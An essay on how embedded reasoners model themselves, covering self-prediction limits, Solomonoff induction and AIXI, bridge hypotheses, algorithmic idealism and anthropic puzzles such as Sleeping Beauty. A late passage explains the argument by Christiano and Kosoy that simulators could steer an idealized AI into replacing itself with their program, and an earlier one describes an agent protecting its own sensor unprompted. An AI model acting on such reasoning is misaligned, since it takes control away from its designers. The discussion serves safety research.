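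Hiding the forecast from a robot doesn't help if the robot can compute it. For any program $P$ that reads a robot's code and outputs "left" or "right", Kleene's recursion theorem lets an engineer write a robot program that obtains its own code, runs $P$ on it and does the opposite, so $P$ is wrong about that robot. This diagonal argument works only if $P$ always produces an output and the robot has enough time and memory to run $P$. If $P$ takes an hour and the robot must turn within a second, the argument fails, and a larger computer outside the robot might predict the robot's turn perfectly.

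In 1960 the neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied a related argument to people. Suppose an observer works out from the state of someone's brain that she will turn left. If her beliefs are part of the brain state that determines her choice, believing the forecast would change the state it was based on. The observer could instead prepare a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But its truth would depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that even in a deterministic world, no forecast of her choice has an unconditional claim to her agreement.

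A forecaster can often account for the effect of the forecast itself. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticizes earlier writing on self-prediction for denying this and cites adaptive control theory as a counterexample. Suppose that displaying a probability $p$ of turning left makes the robot turn left with probability $0.8 - 0.6p$. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, since $0.8 - 0.6(0.5) = 0.5$. No forecast is correct for the contrary robot, whose behavior jumps from one extreme to the other. Reflective oracles, which are idealized devices for predicting programs that consult them, however, avoid this contradiction by randomizing.

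### Limits that more computing power can't remove

Wolpert's 2007 theorems apply to any device that predicts, observes or remembers. The device has a setup $X$, which includes the question it is to answer, and a conclusion $Y$, which can be a lamp that is on for "yes" and off for "no". Both are functions of the complete history $u$ of the universe, because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, some setup $x$ guarantees a correct answer:

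$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl[\,Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\bigr]$$

This must hold in every possible history with that setup. Suppose the question is whether the device's own lamp will be off. To answer correctly, the lamp would have to be on exactly when it is off, so no setup works. Loading the right answer beforehand or letting the device answer after the event doesn't help.

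The argument assumes only that the lamp can be on or off and that the device must be right in every history its setup allows, so it does not depend on the laws of physics or the device's speed. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that the limits on prediction hold even in a finite universe, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It also considers adding a second predictor for the questions the first cannot answer, and an overseer to choose between them, but the three together form another device, which also has a question it cannot answer.

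Two robots can't avoid the problem by predicting each other. Suppose the first has a setup that makes its lamp match the second's, and the second has one that makes its lamp differ from the first's. If the robots can be set up independently, someone could choose both setups at once, and the lamps would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. So two devices that can be set up independently can't both infer each other.

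These theorems rule out a device that is infallible about everything, but they don't rule out a device that answers most particular questions correctly. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some possible device infers it. A robot that fails only on questions about its own lamp could still run the warehouse well.

### Is the world too slow to simulate?

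Soares's argument is about running time. A computable version of Solomonoff induction might consider only programs shorter than some length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Suppose the robot tests 1,000 such programs and runs each for a million steps per turn. Its own computation then takes a billion steps. A program for the whole warehouse has to carry out that computation and more, so it needs over a billion steps per turn and exceeds the robot's limit of a million. Raising the limit to a billion doesn't help, because the robot's own computation then takes a trillion steps. Soares concludes that such a reasoner "would assign zero probability to its own existence", and Bayesian updating can never raise a probability from zero.

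The argument assumes that the reasoner evaluates its hypotheses by running them, and that a program for the world must repeat the reasoner's computation step by step. The length limit alone would be less of an obstacle, because a part can take longer to describe than the whole. A program that prints every whole number fits on one line, but most of the 1,000-digit numbers it prints have no description much shorter than their own digits. Likewise, a short program that states the laws of physics and a simple starting condition might generate a world full of cabinets, each with contents that take far more bits to describe than the program does.

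Running time can sometimes shrink as well. Once the robot has learned that the dock door alternates, a one-line rule reproduces its forecasts about the door without testing 1,000 programs. A world model could replace the cabinet's full computation with that rule and still predict the robot's percepts within the limit. But the model would leave out the heat from a billion steps of computing, which was what mattered in the Heating Up game.

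No shortcut of this kind can work in every world, although one may exist for the particular warehouse the robot is in. Suppose some program well inside the robot's limits always made the same guesses as the robot. A slightly longer program, also inside the limits, could run the first one and print the opposite of each guess. If this second program generated the data, every guess the robot made would be wrong. But the robot gives the second program some probability at the start, so the robot can make only a limited number of mistakes before learning the pattern, which contradicts the supposition.

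The remaining option is to hold a description of the world without running it in full. MIRI suggests that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but work out their consequences only very roughly. Such an agent has the right hypothesis, but to do Bayesian updating it also needs the probability of each observation under that hypothesis. If the robot can't compute what its model of the warehouse implies about the next camera image, it doesn't know how much to raise or lower its confidence in the model when the image arrives.

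## Choosing hypotheses and linking them to experience

Even with unlimited time and a correct model of the warehouse's physics, the robot couldn't compare the model with a camera image. The model describes electric charges on a sensor, but the learning program receives the image as a list of numbers. Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty by using hypotheses about the numbers alone.

A phenomenalist hypothesis describes only a stream of percepts, while a physicalist hypothesis describes a world that contains the reasoner. The choice between them affects what a reasoner can believe, what it can want, and which explanations it finds simple.

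### What each kind can express

A chute leads into the storeroom behind the warehouse, but the robot will never see inside. The storeroom holds fifty crates in one possible world and is empty in another, but the robot's percepts are the same in both because no sound or shadow reaches it. A physicalist reasoner can give each world its own probability, while a phenomenalist reasoner treats them as a single hypothesis. If the owner wants crates in the storeroom, a physicalist robot can have that goal, but a phenomenalist robot can only aim for a percept, such as the sight of a crate entering the chute.

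The contrast is less sharp when the hypotheses are programs. A program usually computes much more than it prints, so two programs could print the same percepts while representing different storerooms in memory. Bensinger mentions Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences about the environment program itself. But Solomonoff's guarantee covers only what a program prints, and the theory doesn't determine which part of the unprinted memory represents a crate.

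Percept-only hypotheses also have trouble with events outside the reasoner's lifetime. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, raised this point in a 2022 podcast interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Evolution and cosmology help explain why people exist, but an agent that defines everything by its own percepts can't state such theories, because they concern a time before it had any. It has the same problem with events after its percepts end. If the owner plans to scrap the cabinet on Friday and wants the dock door to stay locked over the weekend, the weekend lies outside the robot's percept stream. Whether a percept-only hypothesis can represent the end of the stream is a separate dispute.

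In Kosoy's other example, which concerns simplicity, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. The condition "all pixels are black" is short in the language of percepts, but in the language of physics it has to specify this camera among everything else in the universe. Suppose the condition adds 12 bits in the first language and 200 in the second. A phenomenalist robot then gives the strange hypothesis 1/4,096 of the weight of ordinary physics, while a physicalist robot gives it practically none.

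A weight of 1/4,096 may do little harm, and the first towel will probably refute the hypothesis, since the warehouse will look normal when the towel comes off. But there are many short conditions on percepts, and some may first hold when a mistake would be serious.

### Why a physical hypothesis needs a bridge

A world model $W$ written in terms of particles gives no probability to data $x$ such as "pixel 40 reads 212", because pixel readings aren't among the things it describes. A bridge hypothesis $B$ supplies the missing step by stating which physical states go with which percepts. The reasoner can then score the two together:

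$$P(W, B \mid x) \;\propto\; P(x \mid W, B)\; 2^{-\ell(W)-\ell(B)}$$

Here $\ell(W)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the world, including its laws, and $\ell(B)$ is the number needed to describe the bridge. This is a natural extension of Solomonoff's prior, but nobody has shown that it is the right prior for bridges.

A reasoner can learn about a bridge much as it learns about a law. One Monday, all the red crates look blue to the robot and all the blue ones look red. Someone may have repainted them over the weekend, or a technician may have swapped two camera cables. Then the dock door opens and the sky looks red. Repainted crates wouldn't explain that, but swapped cables would, so the robot should now keep its model of the crates and revise its bridge.

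A designer could instead build in one fixed bridge. Bensinger describes an agent, Alice, that exchanges bits with an environment called Everett. Her bridge is an axiom that she perceives 0 when Everett prints 0 and 1 when it prints 1. She can handle a swapped cable by treating it as part of Everett. But she has no hypothesis for a pill that erases her memories, because the pill's effect doesn't arrive as a bit on her input tape.

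### A tile that sees three colors

Bensinger illustrates bridge hypotheses with an imaginary reasoner called Cai, which receives a sequence of colors and has to predict the next ones. The colors are cyan, magenta and yellow, and the record so far is CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY.

Cai supposes that it lives in a closed three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or gray, and its next state depends on the tiles beside it but not on those diagonal to it. Cai assumes it is the black tile in the center. Only the four adjacent tiles can affect it directly, so it guesses that each group of four colors shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

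Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. Translating the record with this bridge gives the following history.

| Round | Colors | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | Black | White | White | Gray |
| 2 | CYYY | Black | White | White | White |
| 3 | CYCM | Black | White | Black | Gray |
| 4 | CYYY | Black | White | White | White |

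The eastern tile alternates between gray and white, and the northern tile turns black once. To explain these changes, Hypothesis A needs fairly complicated laws and four corner tiles that Cai never sees.

Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge but much simpler laws. A bridge can, for instance, make a gray tile in the east look magenta in odd rounds and yellow in even ones. The tile can then stay gray forever, so no law is needed to change it. Hypotheses A and B both fit all sixteen colors, but they imply different tiles and different colors in later rounds.

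Some invented bit counts show how the prior could decide between them.

| | Laws | Bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 30 bits | 5 bits | 35 bits |
| Hypothesis B | 12 bits | 20 bits | 32 bits |

Total length favors B by 8 to 1. If Cai counted only the laws, the odds would favor B by 262,144 to 1, and if it counted only the bridges, they would favor A by 32,768 to 1. A small change in the description language can also reverse the result. If another language added one bit to A's bridge and five to B's, the totals would be 36 and 37 bits, and A would lead by 2 to 1. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, counts this among the dangers of treating laws and bridges as separate categories, because a designer might set the wrong penalty for one of them.

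If A and B made different definite predictions for the fifth round, that round would eliminate at least one of them, whatever the prior. The penalties matter most when two hypotheses agree for a long time, or when the reasoner has to act before their predictions differ.

### Two ways to get the bridge wrong

If bridges carry no complexity penalty, the reasoner will favor the simplest world, however absurd it is. Bensinger imagines a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Together, these bridges amount to a list of the data. Each of Cai's colors is one of three, so listing sixteen of them takes about 25 bits, and each further color adds about 1.6.

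With the invented totals above, this list is shorter than A or B after sixteen colors, so Cai would have little reason yet to believe in any laws. After 24 colors the list takes 38 bits, while a set of laws that still fits takes no more than before. Including the bridge's length in the total therefore rules against the apricot, but only once the record is long enough that a hypothesis with laws takes fewer bits than the list.

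Penalizing the bridge for its complexity works less well against another simple world, one that runs every possible program. A few lines of code describe this world. The bridge then only has to state that Cai's percepts are the output of program number $n$, which takes about as many bits as program $n$ itself. Every percept-only hypothesis can therefore be restated as a "physical" one that is only slightly more complex, so a reasoner could formally have worlds and bridges and still reason like a phenomenalist.

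A bridge that is too simple causes the opposite problem. The simplest possible bridge equates the world with what the reasoner experiences. Cai's world would then consist of cyan, magenta and yellow patches, with no corner tiles behind them. The warehouse robot's world would be a flat sheet of colored dots, and a shelf would stop existing whenever the camera turned away. Laws about dots would have to be very long to explain why the same shelf reappears when the camera turns back.

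A reasoner can also confuse different types of thing. Bensinger gives the example of TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. In one story, Henry Ant fell into a river and his friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity drowned. The program represented falling as gravity moving a character, as though gravity were a character too, so gravity ended up in the river as well. It couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it. A reasoner that doesn't distinguish its percepts from physical objects could make similar mistakes, such as asking how much the color cyan weighs. Bensinger proposes keeping the two types distinct and connecting them with many bridges, all open to revision.

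### Bridges to memory, thought and action

A reasoner can learn from data about itself as well as data about its surroundings. If the robot can sense how much memory it is using, the reading is evidence that the world contains a computer with at least that much memory. If it examines the cabinet under a microscope and finds transistors at two different voltages, it needs a bridge to determine which voltage corresponds to a 0 in its own records and which to a 1. A bridge can also connect two senses, as in Bensinger's example of a person who sees yellow whenever they taste isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas.

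Bridges can also link decisions to movements. Bensinger imagines a larger Cai, made of many tiles, that has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right and wants as many gray tiles as possible. Cai's bridges link its percepts to the left side and its decisions to the right. Cai can then work out that if the sensor broke, its movements would no longer depend on accurate beliefs, and there would be fewer gray tiles. So Cai protects its sensor, although no programmer told it to. It can reason the same way about the parts of its body that hold its memories and goals.

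With bridges of this kind, a reasoner can learn about itself by studying others. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) gives the example of someone who has never taken a hallucinogen but can study people and mice who have, then apply the bridges that hold in their own case to predict how the drug would affect them personally. The warehouse robot might watch a technician add memory to an identical cabinet next door and find that the robot there now remembers older deliveries. It can predict the same result for itself, but only if it regards itself as the same kind of thing as its neighbor.

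### The case that bridges are already there

The dialogue's other speaker is an invented defender of AIXI named Xia. She argues that AIXI has self-models, because an environment program can include a model of the machine that AIXI runs on. Such a program has two parts. One part computes the state of the whole world, $S(t)$, at each time step. The other is a function $f$ that finds the reasoner's machine in that state and reads off its inputs:

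$$x_t = f(S(t))$$

The function $f$ is effectively a bridge. Its length counts toward the length of the program, so Solomonoff's prior already weighs laws and bridges together, and the choice of universal machine determines how much length each adds. Different programs contain different functions, so the evidence can favor one bridge over another. Cai could therefore run Solomonoff induction directly on its sixteen colors, without starting from tiles. If a world of tiles were the best explanation, the leading program would contain such a world.

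Xia also responds to the worry that AIXI perceives only its surroundings. An engineer could attach a scanner that sweeps over the machine's transistors and sends AIXI a 0 or a 1 for the state of each. AIXI could then learn how its body works the same way it learns about anything else.

Three AIXI specialists made similar points in anonymous comments on drafts of Bensinger's posts. One expected that an AIXI with a body would learn a model of itself good enough to think about modifying itself, much as V_V expected of any clever agent. Another thought that AIXI could learn about a hardware change that gives one action the effect of another, just as the robot that records its choices learns about such a change in the hot aisle. This specialist conceded that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but thought the same was true of people.

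Bensinger's first reply in *The Problem with AIXI* is that the scanner only adds percepts. AIXI's equation assumes that its future actions will be the best ones given its intact memories, so AIXI can predict what the scanner will report about a memory cell but can't represent its next decision as depending on that cell. A change in an action's effect doesn't raise this problem, because it leaves the choice itself intact.

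The second reply concerns other minds. AIXI is uncomputable but all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them contains an exact AIXI. If two identical AIXIs met, neither could fully model the other or apply what it learned about the other to itself. The specialists answer that AIXI can still form better and better approximate models of itself. This seems enough for many practical purposes, such as learning that a blocked air vent slows the machine down. But however good the approximation, AIXI still models the machine as one more object in the environment.

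So $f$ serves as a bridge for percepts, and the case for a separate theory of bridges depends mainly on thoughts and decisions. Defenders of Solomonoff induction are right that it already trades off the simplicity of laws against the simplicity of bridges.

### Could bridges disappear in the end?

Bensinger thinks a physical reasoner would need bridges even if it fully understood itself. Such a reasoner might stop believing that percepts and matter are fundamentally different, since its percepts are physical events like any others. But it would still need one process that delivers data, another that holds expectations, and a bridge between them. It would never change its beliefs without the first process, would have nothing to expect or remember without the second, and would collect data but never use them without the bridge.

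A reasoner can use more than one kind of representation for a single physical world, and several may work better than one.

Bensinger says updateless decision theory may be an exception, though he doesn't understand it well enough to judge. An agent that follows this theory decides at the start how to respond to every possible observation and never updates its beliefs, so it may not need to connect data to changing beliefs. In a comment on the post, a reader called Squark describes another approach, which maps every hypothesis onto a built-in model of reality that already contains bridging rules. The reasoner's uncertainty about those rules presumably becomes uncertainty about the mapping.

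### Starting from the observer

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) takes the percept-first view much further. He asks what an observer should expect to experience next, and tries to answer without first assuming a world that contains the observer. The theory starts from self states, abstract patterns that capture everything about an observer at one moment. A person's self state includes unconscious memories as well as current experiences, but not the craters on the far side of the Moon unless the person has seen a photograph of them.

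The theory has two postulates. First, everything there is to say about an observer's past and future depends only on the current self state. Second, the chance of each possible next state is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it. In Solomonoff's theory, that probability describes what an ideal reasoner believes, but Müller treats it as a law of nature that holds whether or not the observer can calculate anything. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sums up the view as "You are an unembedded pattern".

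The most developed version is the bit model, which Müller published in 2020 in a paper called *Law without law*. A self state is a string of bits $x$, and the next state is either $x0$ or $x1$, with chances given by Solomonoff's $M$. Since $M$ isn't the law of any computable world, it is natural to ask why observers should seem to live in an orderly one. The answer is a theorem that Müller calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution over bit sequences, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of its shortest description. If the observer's bits follow $M$, then with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$

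$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \bigl| M(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) - \mu(b \mid x_1 \ldots x_n) \bigr| = 0$$

for both values of the next bit $b$. The bound reverses Solomonoff's guarantee. The forecasts would be certain to converge if $\mu$ generated the bits, and $M$ gives any set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it.

The chance of convergence is therefore at least 1 in 1,024 for a distribution with a 10-bit description, and at least about 1 in a million for one with a 20-bit description.

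After convergence, the observer's experiences develop as if a computation with a short program were producing them. Such a computation starts simply, follows fixed rules and contains much besides the observer's own string. Müller says this computation is what people call the external world, and he regards it as a convenient fiction. Physics would then be a pattern that observers can expect to find in their experience, and need not be assumed at the start.

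Even this theory involves a bridge. Müller notes in a footnote that it makes a world likely only if the observer's place in it is also simple to specify, because a program for $\mu$ has to include both the world and that place. $K(\mu)$ therefore covers the laws and the bridge together, like the totals for Hypotheses A and B.

Müller also supports percept-first reasoning with a thought experiment. Someone divides the Earth, from a kilometer below sea level to a kilometer above it, into cubes a billionth of a meter wide and records what each one is made of. The record would cover fossils, libraries and photographs of distant galaxies. Scientists with enough computing power could work out the laws of physics from it and predict how the record would change. Müller concludes that a long enough string of bits can support the right predictions even if nobody states what the bits refer to.

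This helps the defenders of Solomonoff induction, but the theorems behind it concern the long run and assume that a computable process governs the record. Sienicki (2024) stresses in *Algorithmic Idealism I* that they don't show that the physical world is computable or that any particular encoding of an observer is correct. In a version revised in August 2026, Sienicki calls the emergence of an external world one of the framework's strongest mathematical results, but notes that Müller has proved it only for the bit model.

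In the bit model, strings only grow, so every self state contains a complete record of the earlier ones. McQueen and Müller accept that this is at best approximately true of real observers and say they assume it mainly for technical convenience. The model doesn't fit a robot whose memory card a technician has wiped. Müller suggests that in a version with forgetting, an observer who lost most of their memory might "fall out of the world" and later find themselves in another, but the mathematics for this is unfinished. The observer-first approach is therefore currently weakest on memory damage, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a theory of embedded reasoners.

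A theory must also explain how other people's experiences relate to their bodies. In a physicalist theory, a friend's experiences depend on the friend's brain, so the two always correspond. In Müller's theory, one set of chances governs the friend's self states, and another governs the body that everyone else sees. Müller argues that the two sets agree in ordinary circumstances, and Sienicki reports proofs to this effect in the bit model.

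McQueen is a realist who holds that an external physical world is fundamental. In their joint paper, McQueen and Müller trace their disagreement to whether the theory is coherent and whether it resolves puzzles about observers with many copies.

### How costly bridges could expose a reasoner to manipulation

Kosoy thinks the complexity of bridge rules creates a danger. Physicists' equations may be short, but the rule that connects quantum fields to the pixels of one particular camera is enormously complicated. A Cartesian reasoner has to count the complexity of both against a hypothesis. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy describes how someone could exploit this, following an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

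1. Somewhere there is another universe with fairly simple laws, and it contains intelligent beings who want influence over ours. They work out that people here are building a powerful AI.
2. They simulate what this AI sees and write the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons.
3. The AI compares two explanations of its percepts. In one, it sits in an ordinary building on Earth, and a long bridge leads from physics to its camera. In the other, its percepts come from those electron spins, and the bridge is short.
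4. Both explanations fit all the data so far, so the shorter one wins.

Suppose the ordinary explanation takes 500 bits for the world and 300 for the bridge, and the simulation takes 550 and 150. The simulation is 100 bits shorter, so the AI favors it by $2^{100}$ to 1, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. The 100-bit saving is Kosoy's figure, but the split between world and bridge is only illustrative.

The simulation matches reality until a moment its makers choose. It then diverges in a way that leads the AI to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a particular program, and something terrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself. Its next percepts refute the simulation hypothesis, but by then the other program is in control. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since the simulators could choose forecasts that lead people to do something irreversible. An agent that chooses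 actions is even more vulnerable, because if it always obeys, it never tests the prediction that disobeying would be terrible.

Kosoy admits that the argument sounds absurd at first, but says she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. Its weakest point is probably the size of the saving. The simulators could run many simulations, and the AI's hypothesis has to specify which one supplies its percepts. If that takes more bits than the short bridge saves, the ordinary explanation is simpler. No one has calculated either number, but Kosoy answers that an AI with great influence is an obvious target, so the simulators' motives help to explain why they chose it. The argument also concerns an ideal reasoner that can evaluate whole universes. A robot that allows each hypothesis a million steps per turn could not run a universe containing a civilization, although it might still reason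 about one in outline.

Kosoy's own remedy is to use hypotheses that describe the world from outside, with no privileged place for the reasoner. The reasoner knows its own source code and searches each possible world for places where that code is running. It should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. Hypotheses then don't need a long description of the reasoner's camera, so simulation hypotheses can't gain an advantage by making that description shorter. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy conjectured, but had not proved at the time of the interview, that different agents in the same universe would then reach agreement. If so, an AI would not conclude that it was in a simulation when people with the same evidence had no reason to.

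Kosoy also accepts that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism for themselves. AIXI can't, because the hypothesis would have to include AIXI's own source code, which is infinitely long. But an agent with access to a separate computer might find that the computer can run a short version of the agent's program, and could use that version to state a physicalist hypothesis. Such an agent might escape some of the danger without any special design. Kosoy still thinks the theory is needed to predict the agent's behavior, because the agent could settle on a very different hypothesis from the one its designers expected.

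## Working out which copy you are

A robot that searches a possible world for its own code, as Kosoy proposes, may find the code running in two places. Suppose a second warehouse across town has the same shelves and an identical cabinet, and both cabinets have received exactly the same data so far. The robot could know the position of every atom in both buildings and still not know which building it is in. If a fallen crate blocks the left aisle in only one of them, the robot needs to assign a probability to being in that building. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about who, where or when one is. It can remain after one knows every fact about the world.

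### Why a complete description isn't enough

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. After several laps he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description can replace "I" here. If Perry had thought that the only bearded philosopher in the store was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. Perry calls beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers can disagree about where they are standing even if they agree on every sentence in their guidebook.

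In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If either found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that this knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

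A reasoner can often use its percepts to locate itself in its model of the world. Lewis discusses Perry's example of an amnesiac in a library who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building without learning who or where he is. He could work it out if the books convinced him that exactly one person was seeing what he now sees, and that this person was standing in aisle five. The robot can't do this, because both cabinets receive the same images.

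### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* proposes a rule for such cases. In the paper, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, whose experiences match his at every moment. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

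Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give probability 1/2 to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". Elga's general rule is that two centered worlds deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. Without the restriction to a single possible world, everyone would have to give equal probability to living an ordinary life and to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world, which Elga calls absurd.

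Elga tries to prove the rule in three steps.

1. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Both men wake. Each should give heads 10%, and learning that he was Al wouldn't change this.
2. In another version, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the toss and should still give heads 10%.
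3. The man who wakes in this version knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. This information leaves heads at 10% only if he started out giving equal probability to being Al and being the duplicate.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the second step assumes the conclusion. Suppose Al starts out 90% sure that he is Al. When he wakes in the second version, "heads and Al" has weight 0.1 × 0.9 and "tails and duplicate" has weight 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so his probability for heads rises from 10% to 50%, and his beliefs are still consistent. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to the mistake that leads contestants to keep their first door in the Monty Hall problem.

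Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that one could accept the 10% claim as a premise because it is plausible in itself. They don't find it plausible in itself, but they agree that equal probabilities are reasonable when there is no reason to favor either man. So the rule is a sensible default that a reasoner may depart from when it has grounds for favoring one location.

Elga also admits some discomfort with the rule. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by setting up 100 brains in vats, all sharing his experiences and all facing torture if they surrendered. His probability of being the Force's duplicate would then be only 1/102. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and whether the Earth survived would depend on which side made more.

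### Sleeping Beauty

Copies in different possible worlds raise a further problem. In the version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

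Elga's rule for duplicates doesn't answer this. It splits the probability of tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday, but heads and tails are different worlds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two broader rules their names:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, a reasoner leaves each world's probability as it was and treats itself as a random pick from that world's observers, or from some class of them (the reference class).
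- Under the self-indication assumption, a reasoner multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers there who could be itself, and then splits the result evenly among them.

If each waking counts as one observer and the reference class contains only Beauty's wakings, the self-sampling assumption gives probability 1/2 to the Monday waking after heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings after tails. The self-indication assumption doubles the weight of tails, so each of the three wakings gets probability 1/3.

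| Rule | Dr. Evil is the duplicate | Heads, on waking | Heads, once Beauty learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's rule alone | 1/2 | No answer | No answer |
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Self-indication | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

People who answer 1/2 on waking are known as halfers. They argue that Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. But the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it. A halfer who learns that it is Monday must then give probability 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Lewis defended the halfer answer in 2001 and accepted this result. He replied that when Beauty learns it is Monday, she gets unusual evidence about the future, namely that she isn't in it.

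Elga is a thirder. He first judges that Beauty should give heads 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, which makes "heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" equally likely. His rule makes "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday" equally likely too, so each of the three gets 1/3. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about 1/3 of wakings would follow heads.

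The objection is that on Sunday Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 while knowing that she will give it 1/3 on Monday, although she will learn no new fact and her reasoning won't fail. Elga replies that the date becomes relevant to her belief about the coin only when Beauty wakes. Heads then has probability 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so her overall probability is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

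Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers and proposes a hybrid, in which Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and keeps it at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Bostrom argues that this is consistent with Bayes's rule, even though ruling out a day that was possible only under tails would seem to make heads more likely.

Another weakness of the self-sampling assumption is that its answer depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose the class also includes eight other experiences that occur however the coin lands. Beauty's wakings then make up one experience in nine under heads and two in ten under tails, and the probability of heads falls to about 0.36. With millions of other experiences, it is close to 1/3. Bostrom replies that choosing a reference class may be partly subjective, like choosing a prior.

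The standard objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In it, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher says that this theory is a trillion times more likely and that no experiment is needed.

Defenders of the self-indication assumption reply that ordinary updating also favors larger worlds. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of having exactly your experiences. The chance that somebody has them is about 0.1% in a world of 1,000 people and 0.2% in a world of 2,000, so your evidence favors the larger world by about 2 to 1. But the reply works only while exact duplicates are rare. With ten million people, somebody almost certainly has your experiences, so doubling the population hardly changes that chance, but the self-indication assumption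 still doubles the larger world's weight.

### A separate distribution over locations

Physicists face this problem if the universe is very large. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, point out that everything humanity has recorded may then exist in many places. Almost every theory makes it nearly certain that this record exists somewhere, so its existence somewhere can't help us choose between them.

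Their remedy is to add a second ingredient. A physical theory $T$ gives probabilities for what happens at each place, and a separate distribution $\xi$ gives the probability $\xi_A$ that we are the copy at place $A$. If $D$ is our data so far, the probability that we will observe $q$ next is

$$P(q \mid T, \xi, D) = \sum_A \xi_A \, P(q \text{ at } A \mid T,\, D \text{ at } A)$$

Srednicki and Hartle call $\xi$ the xerographic distribution, after photocopying. No physical theory determines it, so they test $T$ and $\xi$ together.

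They illustrate this with a universe of 100 cycles, each either red or blue and each with a one-half chance of containing an observer. Under one theory every cycle is red, and under the other 50 are. We see red. Under both theories it is practically certain that some observer sees red, so that fact alone favors neither. Specifying $\xi$ makes the choice of reference class an explicit assumption. If $\xi$ is uniform over all observers, our chance of seeing red is 1 under the first theory and 1/2 under the second, so the evidence favors the all-red theory by 2 to 1. If $\xi$ is uniform only over observers who see red, the evidence favors neither theory.

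Srednicki and Hartle don't require $\xi$ to be uniform. Some cosmological models contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by random fluctuation, with false memories. If $\xi$ were uniform over all observers with our data, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and our next observations would be chaotic. A $\xi$ concentrated on places near a Big Bang gives ordinary predictions. Srednicki and Hartle hold that this choice of $\xi$ gains support when its predictions come true.

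But each copy can run such a test only for itself. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.9 to being in the north warehouse, and a lamp then shows red in the north and blue in the south. The robot in the north sees its assumption succeed, while its twin in the south sees it fail.

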